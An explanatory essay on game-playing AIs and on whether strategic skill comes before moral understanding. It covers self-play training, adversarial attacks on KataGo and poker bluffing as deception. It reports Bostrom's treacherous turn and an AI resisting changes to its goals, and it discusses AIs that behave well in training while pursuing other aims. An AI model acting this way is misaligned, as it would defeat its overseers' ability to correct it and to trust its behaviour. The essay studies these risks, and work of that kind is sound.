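# Game-playing and negotiating AIs with strategic skill and no moral concepts

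## Which comes first, strategic skill or moral understanding

Since 2016, AI programs have matched or beaten expert human players at several games that depend on outwitting opponents. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its AlphaStar reached the top league of the real-time war game StarCraft II in 2019. The poker programs Libratus and Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm developed at Carnegie Mellon University, beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017 and 2019. Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate alliances in private messages. It finished in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game in an online league.

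All of these programs have strategic skill, the ability to choose actions that do well against other agents who are also choosing. A moral concept is a representation of a moral property, such as wrongness or betrayal, that applies across varied cases and can guide judgment. Few people would credit AlphaGo with one. Writers on AI risk have therefore cited game systems as evidence that strategic skill can develop without moral understanding. In Alfour's *Dialogue is there a natural abstraction of good*, David Dalrymple (known as davidad) says he once cited AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero this way. Language models seem to have developed in the opposite order, since they could sensibly discuss a betrayal well before they could carry out a long plan. The order matters because it affects what people can still teach a system, and at what stage.

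### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The usual starting point is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. An agent whose final goal was to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay could still be a superb planner.

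Even if there are moral facts that would move any agent who fully understood them, an agent might plan extremely well and still lack whatever faculty that understanding takes. Bostrom can therefore answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is right and be moved to act well. He can also appeal to David Hume, who thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without some desire, but the first answer doesn't depend on Hume's view.

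The thesis concerns which agents are possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the narrower claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as impractical theoretical constructions and as physically possible machines. Neither argument shows how likely engineers are to build such agents.

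Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does not address the order in which a system develops its abilities. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A system in training traces a path across that graph, but the thesis does not describe the path. It also does not cover moral concepts, since its second axis is for goals. The thesis is compatible with a planner that has never represented wrongness and with one that understands wrongness well but is indifferent to it.

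Bostrom allows in passing that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold complex motivations, because they take up memory. He also remarks that an AI with a simple goal is easier to build than one with human-like values. If both claims are right, an AI early in its development will probably have crude goals.

### The classic order and why it looked dangerous

The classic order is the expectation that an AI gains dangerous strategic skill before, or without, moral understanding. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom drew a dilemma from it while discussing the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. While the agent is unintelligent, it may be unable to understand or even represent any value meaningful to humans. If its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may be able to stop them from changing its goals. *Superintelligence 20*,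 a 2015 post from Katja Grace's reading group on the book, quotes the passage.

The post suggests, on Bostrom's behalf, why the machine can't just be left switched off until it is clever enough to understand. The system gets its concepts by dealing with the world for a while, so it has to be running to learn them, and while it runs it already has motivations of some kind.

Bostrom derives this resistance to new goals from the agent's current goal, whatever that is, so it requires no malice. If the sand-counter's engineers plan to make it care about people instead, it can predict that fewer grains will get counted, which gives it a reason to stop them. This resistance is a tendency, and Bostrom lists exceptions. For instance, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, because partners will not make deals with an agent they cannot trust.

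In "motivational scaffolding", one of the book's proposed remedies, the makers give the AI interim values, let it learn about the world, and replace those values with the ones they really want once its concepts are good enough to express them. This requires a period when the AI understands enough to be taught and either can't prevent the change or is willing to accept it. There may be no such period if the AI develops strategic skill before moral understanding.

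The makers might also misread the period they do get. A passage of *Superintelligence* that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* describes a team testing a promising AI in a sealed environment. The AI becomes more cooperative as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it begins without warning to optimise the world according to its own values, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It may have cooperated only to build up strength. But the turn can also happen without any early pretence. In Bostrom's example, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy gives useful answers and earns money, until it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. In both cases, an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

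Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom grants that a superintelligence told to make us happy may well understand that we did not mean electrodes. In his story, the harm arises because this understanding comes too late to help set the goal. The programmers had to put "happiness" into code before any machine understood the word.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism *Superintelligence 20* reproduces, thought that understanding ethics as present-day people do was one of the easier problems facing AI, and that a dangerous AI would need that understanding. Bostrom describes a superintelligence skilled at social manipulation, but Davis argued that a machine that seemed completely amoral would be at a great disadvantage in manipulating anybody. If Davis is right, an AI cannot develop much strategic skill against people without a working knowledge of their morals. His argument is weaker evidence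 that the AI would act on that knowledge. Davis found it hard to see the technical difficulty in getting an AI to follow a morality it understood, but his opponents completely disagree with him about this.

### What language models changed

Language models may reverse the order, learning moral concepts before they become capable strategic agents. A language model gets most of its early training from predicting the next word in a very large amount of human text. People in that text accuse, forgive and make excuses, and a program that predicts their words well has to pick up some of the regularities behind them. This stage of training doesn't require the model to beat an opponent. It also weakens the argument that an AI must already be operating, with goals of its own, before it can acquire human concepts, because a model can learn a great deal about promises from text before anyone has it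 act on anything.

The best-known case that this should change people's minds is Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). It addressed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group long pessimistic about AI risk. Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed users' intent rather than their literal wording when the two differed.

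Barnett thought GPT-4 came close to achieving what MIRI called value identification, which means producing an explicit function that can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person can. This task lies between understanding human values and caring about them. An AI that privately understands human values does not provide such a function, since it might lie or stay silent, but anyone could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask for its judgment. From their essays and talks, he concluded that MIRI's researchers had expected both value identification and making an AI care to be hard, and he thought value identification was turning out easier than they had said. He did not argue that MIRI had expected AIs to be ignorant of human values or that GPT-4 cared about them, and he later regretted wording that had let readers overstate his claim.

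On timing, Barnett cited Bensinger's admission that he and Yudkowsky did not predict GPT-3 or GPT-4 levels of language ability so early, before AI could match humans in general science, and that this was an update to some of their models. Barnett guessed that people who expect machines to understand language only just before they become generally intelligent will not plan to use that understanding to help align them. He also cited a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky applauded the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". This is weaker evidence because, as Chris van Merwijk observed in the discussion under the post, the remark drew on chess, where computers took a few decades to get from legal moves to beating grandmasters, and a gap of that length between understanding language and superintelligence would not refute it.

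Yudkowsky denied that the news was relevant. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what humans approve of. He considered it straightforward to get human values into an AI's predictions but hard to get them into its preferences, and he compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The commenter gallabytes answered that nobody disputed what a superintelligence would understand. The dispute was "entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence", where a good deal of understanding had appeared early. This reply bears more directly on which comes first, because Yudkowsky's statement is about superintelligence and the classic order is about the AIs that precede it.

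Bensinger gave a reason to doubt that an early understanding of morality helps much. He argued that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that weakens an AI's grasp of human psychology will probably weaken its grasp of economics too, so pressure to be competent corrects the flaw. But an AI that cares less about human welfare need not be any worse at astrophysics.

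Another commenter, 1a3orn, objected that this depends on what the trainers choose to penalise. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, then training punishes wrong behaviour just as it punishes wrong facts, and the feedback becomes finer as the mistakes become subtler. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI trained to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it ends up wanting to calculate digits of pi, and believes that producing diamonds is the best way to get there. It behaves the same in training as an AI that wants diamonds, so training doesn't select against it. This is the treacherous turn again, which is hard to rule out from behaviour alone. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to current systems, arguing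 that acting nicely 95 percent of the time does not make an AI 95 percent nice.

One reply from the pessimistic side of the same discussion said that the success of deep learning made alignment much less likely to be solved, because the systems it produces are so opaque. It said that the central place of language models made a solution slightly more likely, because readable sentences might play a part in the machine's thinking. Both camps accept that models were answering moral questions competently long before any superintelligence existed. The period that motivational scaffolding calls for, when a system understands but cannot yet resist, seems to have occurred. The camps disagree about whether training during that period can make a system care about what it understands.

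### Why games are the test case, and the terms they need

Game systems offer a way to check all this outside language. Their strategic skill can be measured by their results against strong players, and their designers know what went into the training. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and the poker programs were not trained to predict prose, though Cicero is an exception because it contains a language model. Games also provide evidence about how long the teachable period might last. According to *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of superhuman AI, board game programs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before vastly surpassing it. But a Go program never acquires moral concepts, so it can illustrate strategic skill without moral understanding but cannot show which comes first in a system that ends up with both.

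Noughts and crosses is a zero-sum game: if a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the two players' scores always add up to zero. *Reinforcement Learning in Classic Games*, a set of study notes, defines a zero-sum game as one where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. The two players in such a game have nothing to bargain over. Diplomacy differs because it has seven players, and two of them can both gain at the expense of a third, which gives them a reason to talk.

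In noughts and crosses, both players also see the whole board. In a variant called phantom noughts and crosses, neither player sees the other's marks, and a player discovers one only by trying to take an occupied square. This variant has hidden information, which means facts that some players know and others do not. The standard example is the cards in a poker hand. When information is hidden, a player must choose based on what the opponent probably has and consider what each move reveals.

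A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. On the empty board, a policy for noughts and crosses might play the centre with probability 0.6 and each corner with probability 0.1. A value function is a learned estimate of how well a player will do from a given situation. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning 1* describe reward as what is good, and value as what is good because it predicts reward. Taking the centre square brings no reward in itself, but it has value because wins tend to follow.

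Reinforcement learning is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. In the slides' noughts and crosses example, the program keeps a table with an estimated value for every position and plays many games. Suppose every unfinished position starts at 0 and a win is worth 1. When the program completes a row of crosses, it moves its estimate for the position before the winning move a small step towards 1, say a tenth of the way, from 0 to 0.1. In later games, the estimates for positions that lead to that one rise a little too. Credit for the win spreads backwards towards the opening in this way, and the program increasingly chooses moves that lead to positions with high estimates.

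In self-play, a system improves by playing against copies of itself. An exercise in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning is to work out what would happen if a noughts-and-crosses program trained this way, with both sides learning. In *Introduction*, a published solution, one reader answers that the program would learn the true value of every position, because in the long run each side would find the best strategy against the other. That holds provided the program keeps trying moves it currently rates as bad; otherwise it may never correct those ratings. As each copy improves, it becomes a harder opponent for the other, and the process can settle only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its own policy alone. In noughts and crosses, that means a draw every time, and the program can get there by learning only from positions,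 legal moves and final scores.

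## How a program learns strategy by playing itself

### What counts as strategic skill

Strategic skill means choosing well against others who are also choosing, and it is always skill at a particular game against some range of opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, one can measure a policy's skill by its average score against the opponents it is likely to meet, or by its average score against the opponent that does best against it. The policy's exploitability is how far that second score falls below the score that perfect play guarantees.

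The two measures can rank players differently. In rock-paper-scissors, perfect play guarantees an average score of 0. A player who always picks rock does very well against people who favour scissors, but has an exploitability of 1, because someone who always picks paper wins every time. A player who picks each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0, but gains nothing from the people who favour scissors.

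Calculation, or working out what follows from a series of moves, helps in most games but doesn't require an opponent. A program that solves Rubik's cubes does a lot of it. Planning is also broader than strategy. A route planner picks a sequence of actions to reach a goal, and traffic may upset the plan, but no opponent is working against it. Strategic skill also doesn't imply agency in the world, the ability to pursue goals across open-ended situations. A chess program can only make legal chess moves, which can't prevent anyone from turning it off.

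A complete table for noughts and crosses, with a best move for every position, is a harder case. The table never loses, so it has strategic skill by this definition. The definition concerns results, and an opponent gets the same results against the table as against a person who works out the same moves afresh. This holds even if looking up a move isn't choosing one and the choosing happened when someone filled in the table. The table can't improve or learn a second game, because those abilities belong to the procedure that produced it.

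Nobody can write such a table for Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, the creator of the open-source Go program KataGo says that the largest board with a rigorous solution is 5×5 or possibly 5×6. The full board is 19×19 and allows roughly 10¹⁷² positions. Even on a 9×9 board, Wu's book of opening moves, built with a version of KataGo he trained for that size, often gives a player a 70 percent chance of winning, whereas a solved position would be a certain win, a certain loss or exactly even.

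### From human games to self-play

A program for full-size Go therefore has to judge positions it has never met. AlphaGo did this with neural networks, which are functions that have a very large number of adjustable parameters and can apply what they learn from some positions to others. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's policy networks, which select moves, and its value networks, which evaluate positions. The networks learned partly by imitating moves from human experts' games and partly by reinforcement learning from self-play. This version won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. A later version beat Lee Sedol 4–1.

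AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned strategy without borrowing it from people, whereas AlphaGo had started by imitating them. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) explains that AlphaGo Zero received the rules of Go but no human games and no advice on how to play. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

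DeepMind had still chosen a kind of network that happens to suit Go, where the same local patterns matter all over the board. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which has somewhat less of this help and plays chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. A second paper on the program appeared in *Science* in 2018. AlphaGo Zero had learned from rotated and reflected copies of each position. This is valid in Go but not in chess, where pawns only move forward, so AlphaZero does without them. It uses almost the same settings for all three games, though DeepMind trained a separate network for each.

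### One training cycle

AlphaZero's network takes a position s and produces two outputs. The policy, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The value function's output, v, is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game. The parameters are random at the start of training, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search. It simulates many continuations from the current position and keeps a record of where they led. At each position in the tree, it follows the move a with the highest total of

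Q(a) + k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value that earlier simulations found after move a, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move, called the prior. N(a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the sum is large for moves that have a high prior but have rarely been tried. It shrinks as a move is tried more often, so the choice eventually depends mainly on Q.

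Suppose there are two legal moves, k is 1, and the search has run 16 simulations, so that √N is 4.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visits so far | 13 | 3 |
| Average value Q | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Exploration term | 0.7 × 4 / 14 = 0.20 | 0.3 × 4 / 4 = 0.30 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The search tries B, even though A has the higher prior and average value, because it has tried B only three times. The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree, which the network evaluates. After this simulation, A's total is about 0.46. If the network's value is −0.20, B's average falls to 0.10 and its total to about 0.35, so the next simulation goes to A. If the value is +0.60, B's average rises to 0.30 and its total to about 0.55, so the search tries B again.

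AlphaZero's search chooses the opponent's replies with the same rule and the same network it uses for its own moves, but from the opponent's point of view. It has no separate model of the opponent, so it plans as if it were playing against itself, as it actually is during self-play.

When the search ends, the share of visits that each move received becomes a new set of probabilities, π. The program picks its move from these, the other side does the same, and the game goes on until the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the parameters θ to reduce this loss, a measure of error:

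l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, and the third penalizes large parameters. Suppose the network gave moves A and B probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and predicted a result of 0.2. The search made 80 percent of its visits to A, and the player won. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second is about 0.53, and would be 0.50 if the network had given probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. So training raises the estimate for this position and shifts some probability from B to A.

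The cycle works because the network plays better with the search than without it. Wu describes the cycle to Go Magic as a feedback loop in which the search produces examples of how a somewhat stronger player would move, the network learns to predict those moves, and the improved network makes the next search stronger.

Only the result of the game enters this loss from outside. The search probabilities π are also a training target, but they come from the network's own value estimates, which are trained to match results, and from the actual results when the search reaches the end of a game. A win in Go by half a point counts the same as a win by fifty. The opponent's interests count only in reverse, since one side's +1 is the other's −1. If the network forms concepts, it does so because they help it predict moves and winners.

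Such sparse feedback is also a practical problem. Wu points out that a game contains plenty of information about which moves worked but only one signal about who won, so the part of the network that predicts the winner learns more slowly and with more noise. He addressed this in KataGo partly by sampling fewer positions from each game and playing more games.

### How strong AlphaZero became

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours of training. It took less than two hours to overtake Elmo, a champion shogi program, and eight to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Training this quickly required a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the networks.

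Silver and colleagues then ran matches of 100 games at one minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It won 90 games against Elmo, drew 2 and lost 8. It also beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, a much narrower margin than AlphaGo Zero's earlier 100–0 win. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, AlphaZero was the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong.

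The chess match also shows that strategic skill is different from the amount of calculation. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second, nearly 900 times fewer than Stockfish's 70 million. Stockfish judged positions by features that people had designed and tuned over many years, while AlphaZero's network had learned which few lines were worth examining. During self-play, AlphaZero also rediscovered the twelve most common human openings. Human players had evidently found much of what works in chess, and a program could find it again without learning it from people.

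### How weak players beat superhuman programs

Idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where exploitability is zero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether, in practice, KataGo had few weaknesses left after tens of millions of self-play games. KataGo is the strongest Go program available to the public, and it follows AlphaZero's method with improvements that reduce the computation needed for training.

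Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas AlphaZero uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The researchers could run KataGo on any position, but they did not use its internal parameters.

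Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. A simple restriction on passing stopped this exploit, which looks like a technicality. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the restricted version, and this one found a weakness in how KataGo evaluates the board.

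The new adversary draws KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better with more search, but at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

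The adversary beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go poorly, and it loses to amateurs who would themselves lose to KataGo. A Go expert among the researchers learned the adversary's method by studying its games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

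Wu's explanation is that the network learned a rule of thumb that usually works. A group of stones in Go is safe if it surrounds two "eyes", empty points that the opponent can't fill. Players can usually tell a real eye from a false one by looking at the corner points around it, but this check fails when a group loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in self-play, so the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups and misjudges the looped ones.

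### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against one of the newer networks at only 32 visits per move. But after more training against the newer networks, it used a slightly different version of the attack to win 47 percent of its games at 4,096 visits.

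Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to break three defences:

- **More hand-made positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding examples of the attack to its training. A new adversary with a larger ring still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Another discovered an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91 percent against an earlier network at 512 visits.
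- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 percent of its games at 512 visits, though only 4 percent at 4,096. The last attacker from the race itself did better against deep search, winning 42 percent at 65,536 visits.
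- **A different kind of network.** KataGo's network processed the board mostly through small local patches, which might explain why it misread large rings. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It lost 78 percent of its games to a ring attack at 65,536 visits.

Because the weakness remained after the network was changed, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits gains little from exploring positions that both of them misjudge. They did not test this directly. If they are right, training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, might help.

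More recent designs have reduced the problem. Ju, Wu and colleagues, in the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the older kind and cut the ring attack's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. However, they tested against 24 existing games by the original adversary, and resisting a fixed attack had already proved the easy part. KataGo has since adopted transformers, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights in ordinary play. Wu told Go Magic that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved because there are too many variations to cover with examples.

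### How deep the skill goes

Judged by its average results, KataGo is as skilled as it looked before the attacks. It almost always beats people who play normal Go on even terms. But the margin may be smaller than many assumed. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, as Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reported. He won the deciding game without a trick, by avoiding fights and holding on to territory. The handicap gave him an estimated 99 percent chance of winning at the outset, and he had five hours to think while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. But KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals who had the same handicap, and few people expected Shin to win the match.

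KataGo does badly on the exploitability measure. The adversary did have thousands of days of processor time to practise against an opponent that could not learn from its losses, and a human champion under the same conditions might also turn out to have a habit that loses games. But a champion who lost a ring of stones this way would probably see the problem after a game or two. KataGo had to learn the variants that defeated each new defence almost one by one, even though people find them all about equally easy to handle.

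AlphaZero and KataGo therefore remain good examples of strategic skill learned without human games, as long as "superhuman" refers to their results against ordinary opponents. The attacks also show that we can infer little from those results about what a program understands. KataGo became far stronger than amateurs without learning the idea of a ring-shaped group, which amateurs grasp after a few examples.

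## Bluffing, feinting and feigned interest

The ring attack on KataGo hid nothing, since both players in Go see every stone. A Go player can set a trap but cannot misrepresent the position. In poker, some information is hidden, so a bet can mislead. The mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), treated bluffing as a subject for mathematics, though he noted that people generally thought it was purely psychological. The arithmetic of a single bet shows why a program that only tries to win chips will learn to bluff.

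### The arithmetic of one bet

Suppose the pot contains P, and one player, the bettor, can bet B. The bettor's hand is either certain to win or certain to lose, and only the bettor knows which. If the bettor checks (declines to bet), the stronger hand takes the pot. If the bettor bets, the opponent can fold and give up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot and both bets. Ferguson and Ferguson call this model Basic Endgame in *The Endgame in Poker*.

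A bettor who never bluffs earns little from good hands, because every bet then signals a winner and the opponent can fold each time. A bettor who bluffs too often will lose money to an opponent who always calls. The best policy is to bluff just often enough that the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. Let q be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins P + B against a bluff and loses B against a winning hand, while a fold wins and loses nothing. The opponent is therefore indifferent when

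q × (P + B) = (1 − q) × B, which gives q = B / (P + 2B)

For a bet the size of the pot, q is one third.

The opponent also has to find a balance, since folding too often makes every bluff profitable. Let c be the probability of a call. A bluff wins P when the opponent folds and loses B when the opponent calls, so the bettor is indifferent between bluffing and giving up when

(1 − c) × P = c × B, which gives c = P / (P + B)

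For a pot-sized bet, c is one half.

In a game with a $100 pot and a $100 bet, the bettor holds a winning hand half the time. A bettor who never bluffs collects the pot with every winner and averages $50 a hand. A bettor who bluffs with every losing hand also averages $50 once the opponent starts calling every bet. But a bettor who bluffs with half of the losing hands averages $75, whatever the opponent does. Against an opponent who calls half the time, the bluffs earn nothing, and the extra $25 comes from the winning hands, which the opponent now has to call half the time as well. If winning hands are rarer, the bettor should bluff less. *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* describes a player who has a winning hand a quarter of the time and should bluff with one sixth of the other hands, so that one third of the bets are bluffs, as in the first example.

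The same fraction appears in a more realistic model by John von Neumann, in which hands range from 0 to 1 and a middling hand may win without a bet. Ferguson and Ferguson calculate in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* that with a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet the best two ninths of hands and the worst ninth. Players should bluff with their worst hands because with a middling hand they do better to check and hope to win the comparison.

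### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker has far too many situations to solve by hand. Libratus and Pluribus learned by self-play using a method called counterfactual regret minimisation. For each action in each situation, the program keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the policy it was following. This total is the action's regret, a technical term that implies no feeling. Training goes as follows:

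1. Both sides start with random policies.
2. The program simulates a hand and picks one player to update.
3. At each of that player's decisions, it estimates what every available action would have earned against the other side's current policy.
4. It subtracts the average result of the player's current policy from each action's result, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
5. The player's new policy chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regret.
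6. The program switches to the other player and repeats the process many times.

Here are the first six updates for the $100 game. With a winning hand, the bettor bets every time from the second update onwards.

| Update | Player | Result of each action | Regret so far | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opponent facing a bet | Call +50, fold 0 | Call 25, fold −25 | Always call |
| 2 | Bettor with a losing hand | Bluff −100, check 0 | Bluff −50, check 50 | Never bluff |
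| 3 | Opponent facing a bet | Call −100, fold 0 | Call 25, fold 75 | Call a quarter of the time |
| 4 | Bettor with a losing hand | Bluff +50, check 0 | Bluff 0, check 50 | Never bluff |
| 5 | Opponent facing a bet | Call −100, fold 0 | Call −50, fold 100 | Never call |
| 6 | Bettor with a losing hand | Bluff +100, check 0 | Bluff 100, check 50 | Bluff two thirds of the time |

In the first update, the bettor is still betting at random, so half of all bets are bluffs and the opponent starts to call. That makes bluffing unprofitable, so the bettor stops, which makes calling unprofitable. By the sixth update, the opponent no longer calls and the bettor is bluffing again. The policies keep swinging like this, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average over all the updates approaches a Nash equilibrium. In this game's equilibrium, the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands and the opponent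 calls half of the bets. The only inputs are the rules and the money won or lost.

### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus played heads-up (two-player) poker, which has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points by Brown and Sandholm's count in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018). It therefore trained on a simplified version that treated similar hands and similar bets as the same, which gave it a rough plan for the whole game that Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint. During play, Libratus used the blueprint for the early betting and worked out a finer policy for the later rounds as it reached them. Overnight, it computed responses to bet sizes that the blueprint had left out and its human opponents had used often.

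In poker, the value of a bet depends on how often the player would make the same bet with other hands, so a poker program's search can't give each position a single value, as AlphaZero's does. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player chooses first, in secret. If that player's program assumes that the opponent will choose at random, every first choice looks equally good, and the program may always play rock, which is easy to exploit.

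Pluribus avoids this mistake in two ways. When it searches, it assumes that each player can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or versions of it that fold, call or raise more often. It also works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding and balances its bets across all of them before acting on its actual cards.

Libratus played four specialists in heads-up poker over 20 days in January 2017. Pluribus played six-player poker in two formats. In one, five professionals from a pool of 13 played against one copy of Pluribus. In the other, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson (who co-wrote the two papers on poker models above) each played 5,000 hands against five copies. The table gives win rates in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The Pluribus figures come from *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*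 (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

| Match | Hands | Win rate | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against one professional at a time | 120,000 | 147 | – | 0.0002 |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 47.7 | 25.0 | 0.028 |
| Five copies of Pluribus against one professional | 10,000 | 32.7 | 14.9 | 0.014 |

The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least this good for the program if it were no better than its opponents. The evidence is very strong for Libratus and weaker for Pluribus, even though Brown and Sandholm used a statistical technique that removes much of the luck from Pluribus's score. They tested only whether Pluribus was better, and a standard 95 percent interval for its match against five professionals would run from about −1 to 97. But Pluribus came out ahead in both formats, and its results stayed fairly steady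 over the 12 days against the five professionals, which suggests that they didn't find a weakness to exploit.

With more than two players, regret minimisation is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and a player following an equilibrium policy can still lose if the others are following a different equilibrium. Pluribus still beat professional poker players. It learned without records of human play, and computing its blueprint on rented machines would have cost about $144. Its play supported the professionals' view that just calling the big blind is usually a mistake, but it opened the betting in a new round after calling in the last one far more often than they do. A program that had learned by copying professionals would probably not have differed in this way, so Pluribus's bluffs are good evidence that self-play alone can produce misleading behaviour.

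### Whether a bluff is deception

Carnegie Mellon University published a video of Pluribus making a huge bluff against professionals and winning the pot. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) include this bluff in *AI Deception*, their survey of deceptive AI systems, although they wrongly describe Pluribus as a heads-up program. They define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. Their definition is behavioural because it is hard to say whether an AI system has beliefs or desires, and they think what matters for reducing risk is whether it does things that would count as deceptive in a person. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside, but requires that the false belief lead the other party to act in a way that benefits the system. A successful bluff fits both definitions, since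 the opponent mistakes a weak hand for a strong one and gives up the pot.

But a good opponent knows how often Pluribus bluffs. If a perfect bettor makes a pot-sized bet, an opponent who puts the chance of a bluff at one third has made no mistake, so it may seem odd to say that this opponent holds a false belief. The economist Joel Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls an action deceptive, roughly, if another available action would have left the other player's beliefs closer to the truth. In the one-bet game, checking with a losing hand would have shown the opponent that it was a loser. Betting leaves the opponent thinking that a winning hand is twice as likely as a losing one, so the bluff is deceptive even against an opponent who reasons perfectly. It is not a lie in Sobel's sense, because a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, and a bet doesn't state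 anything.

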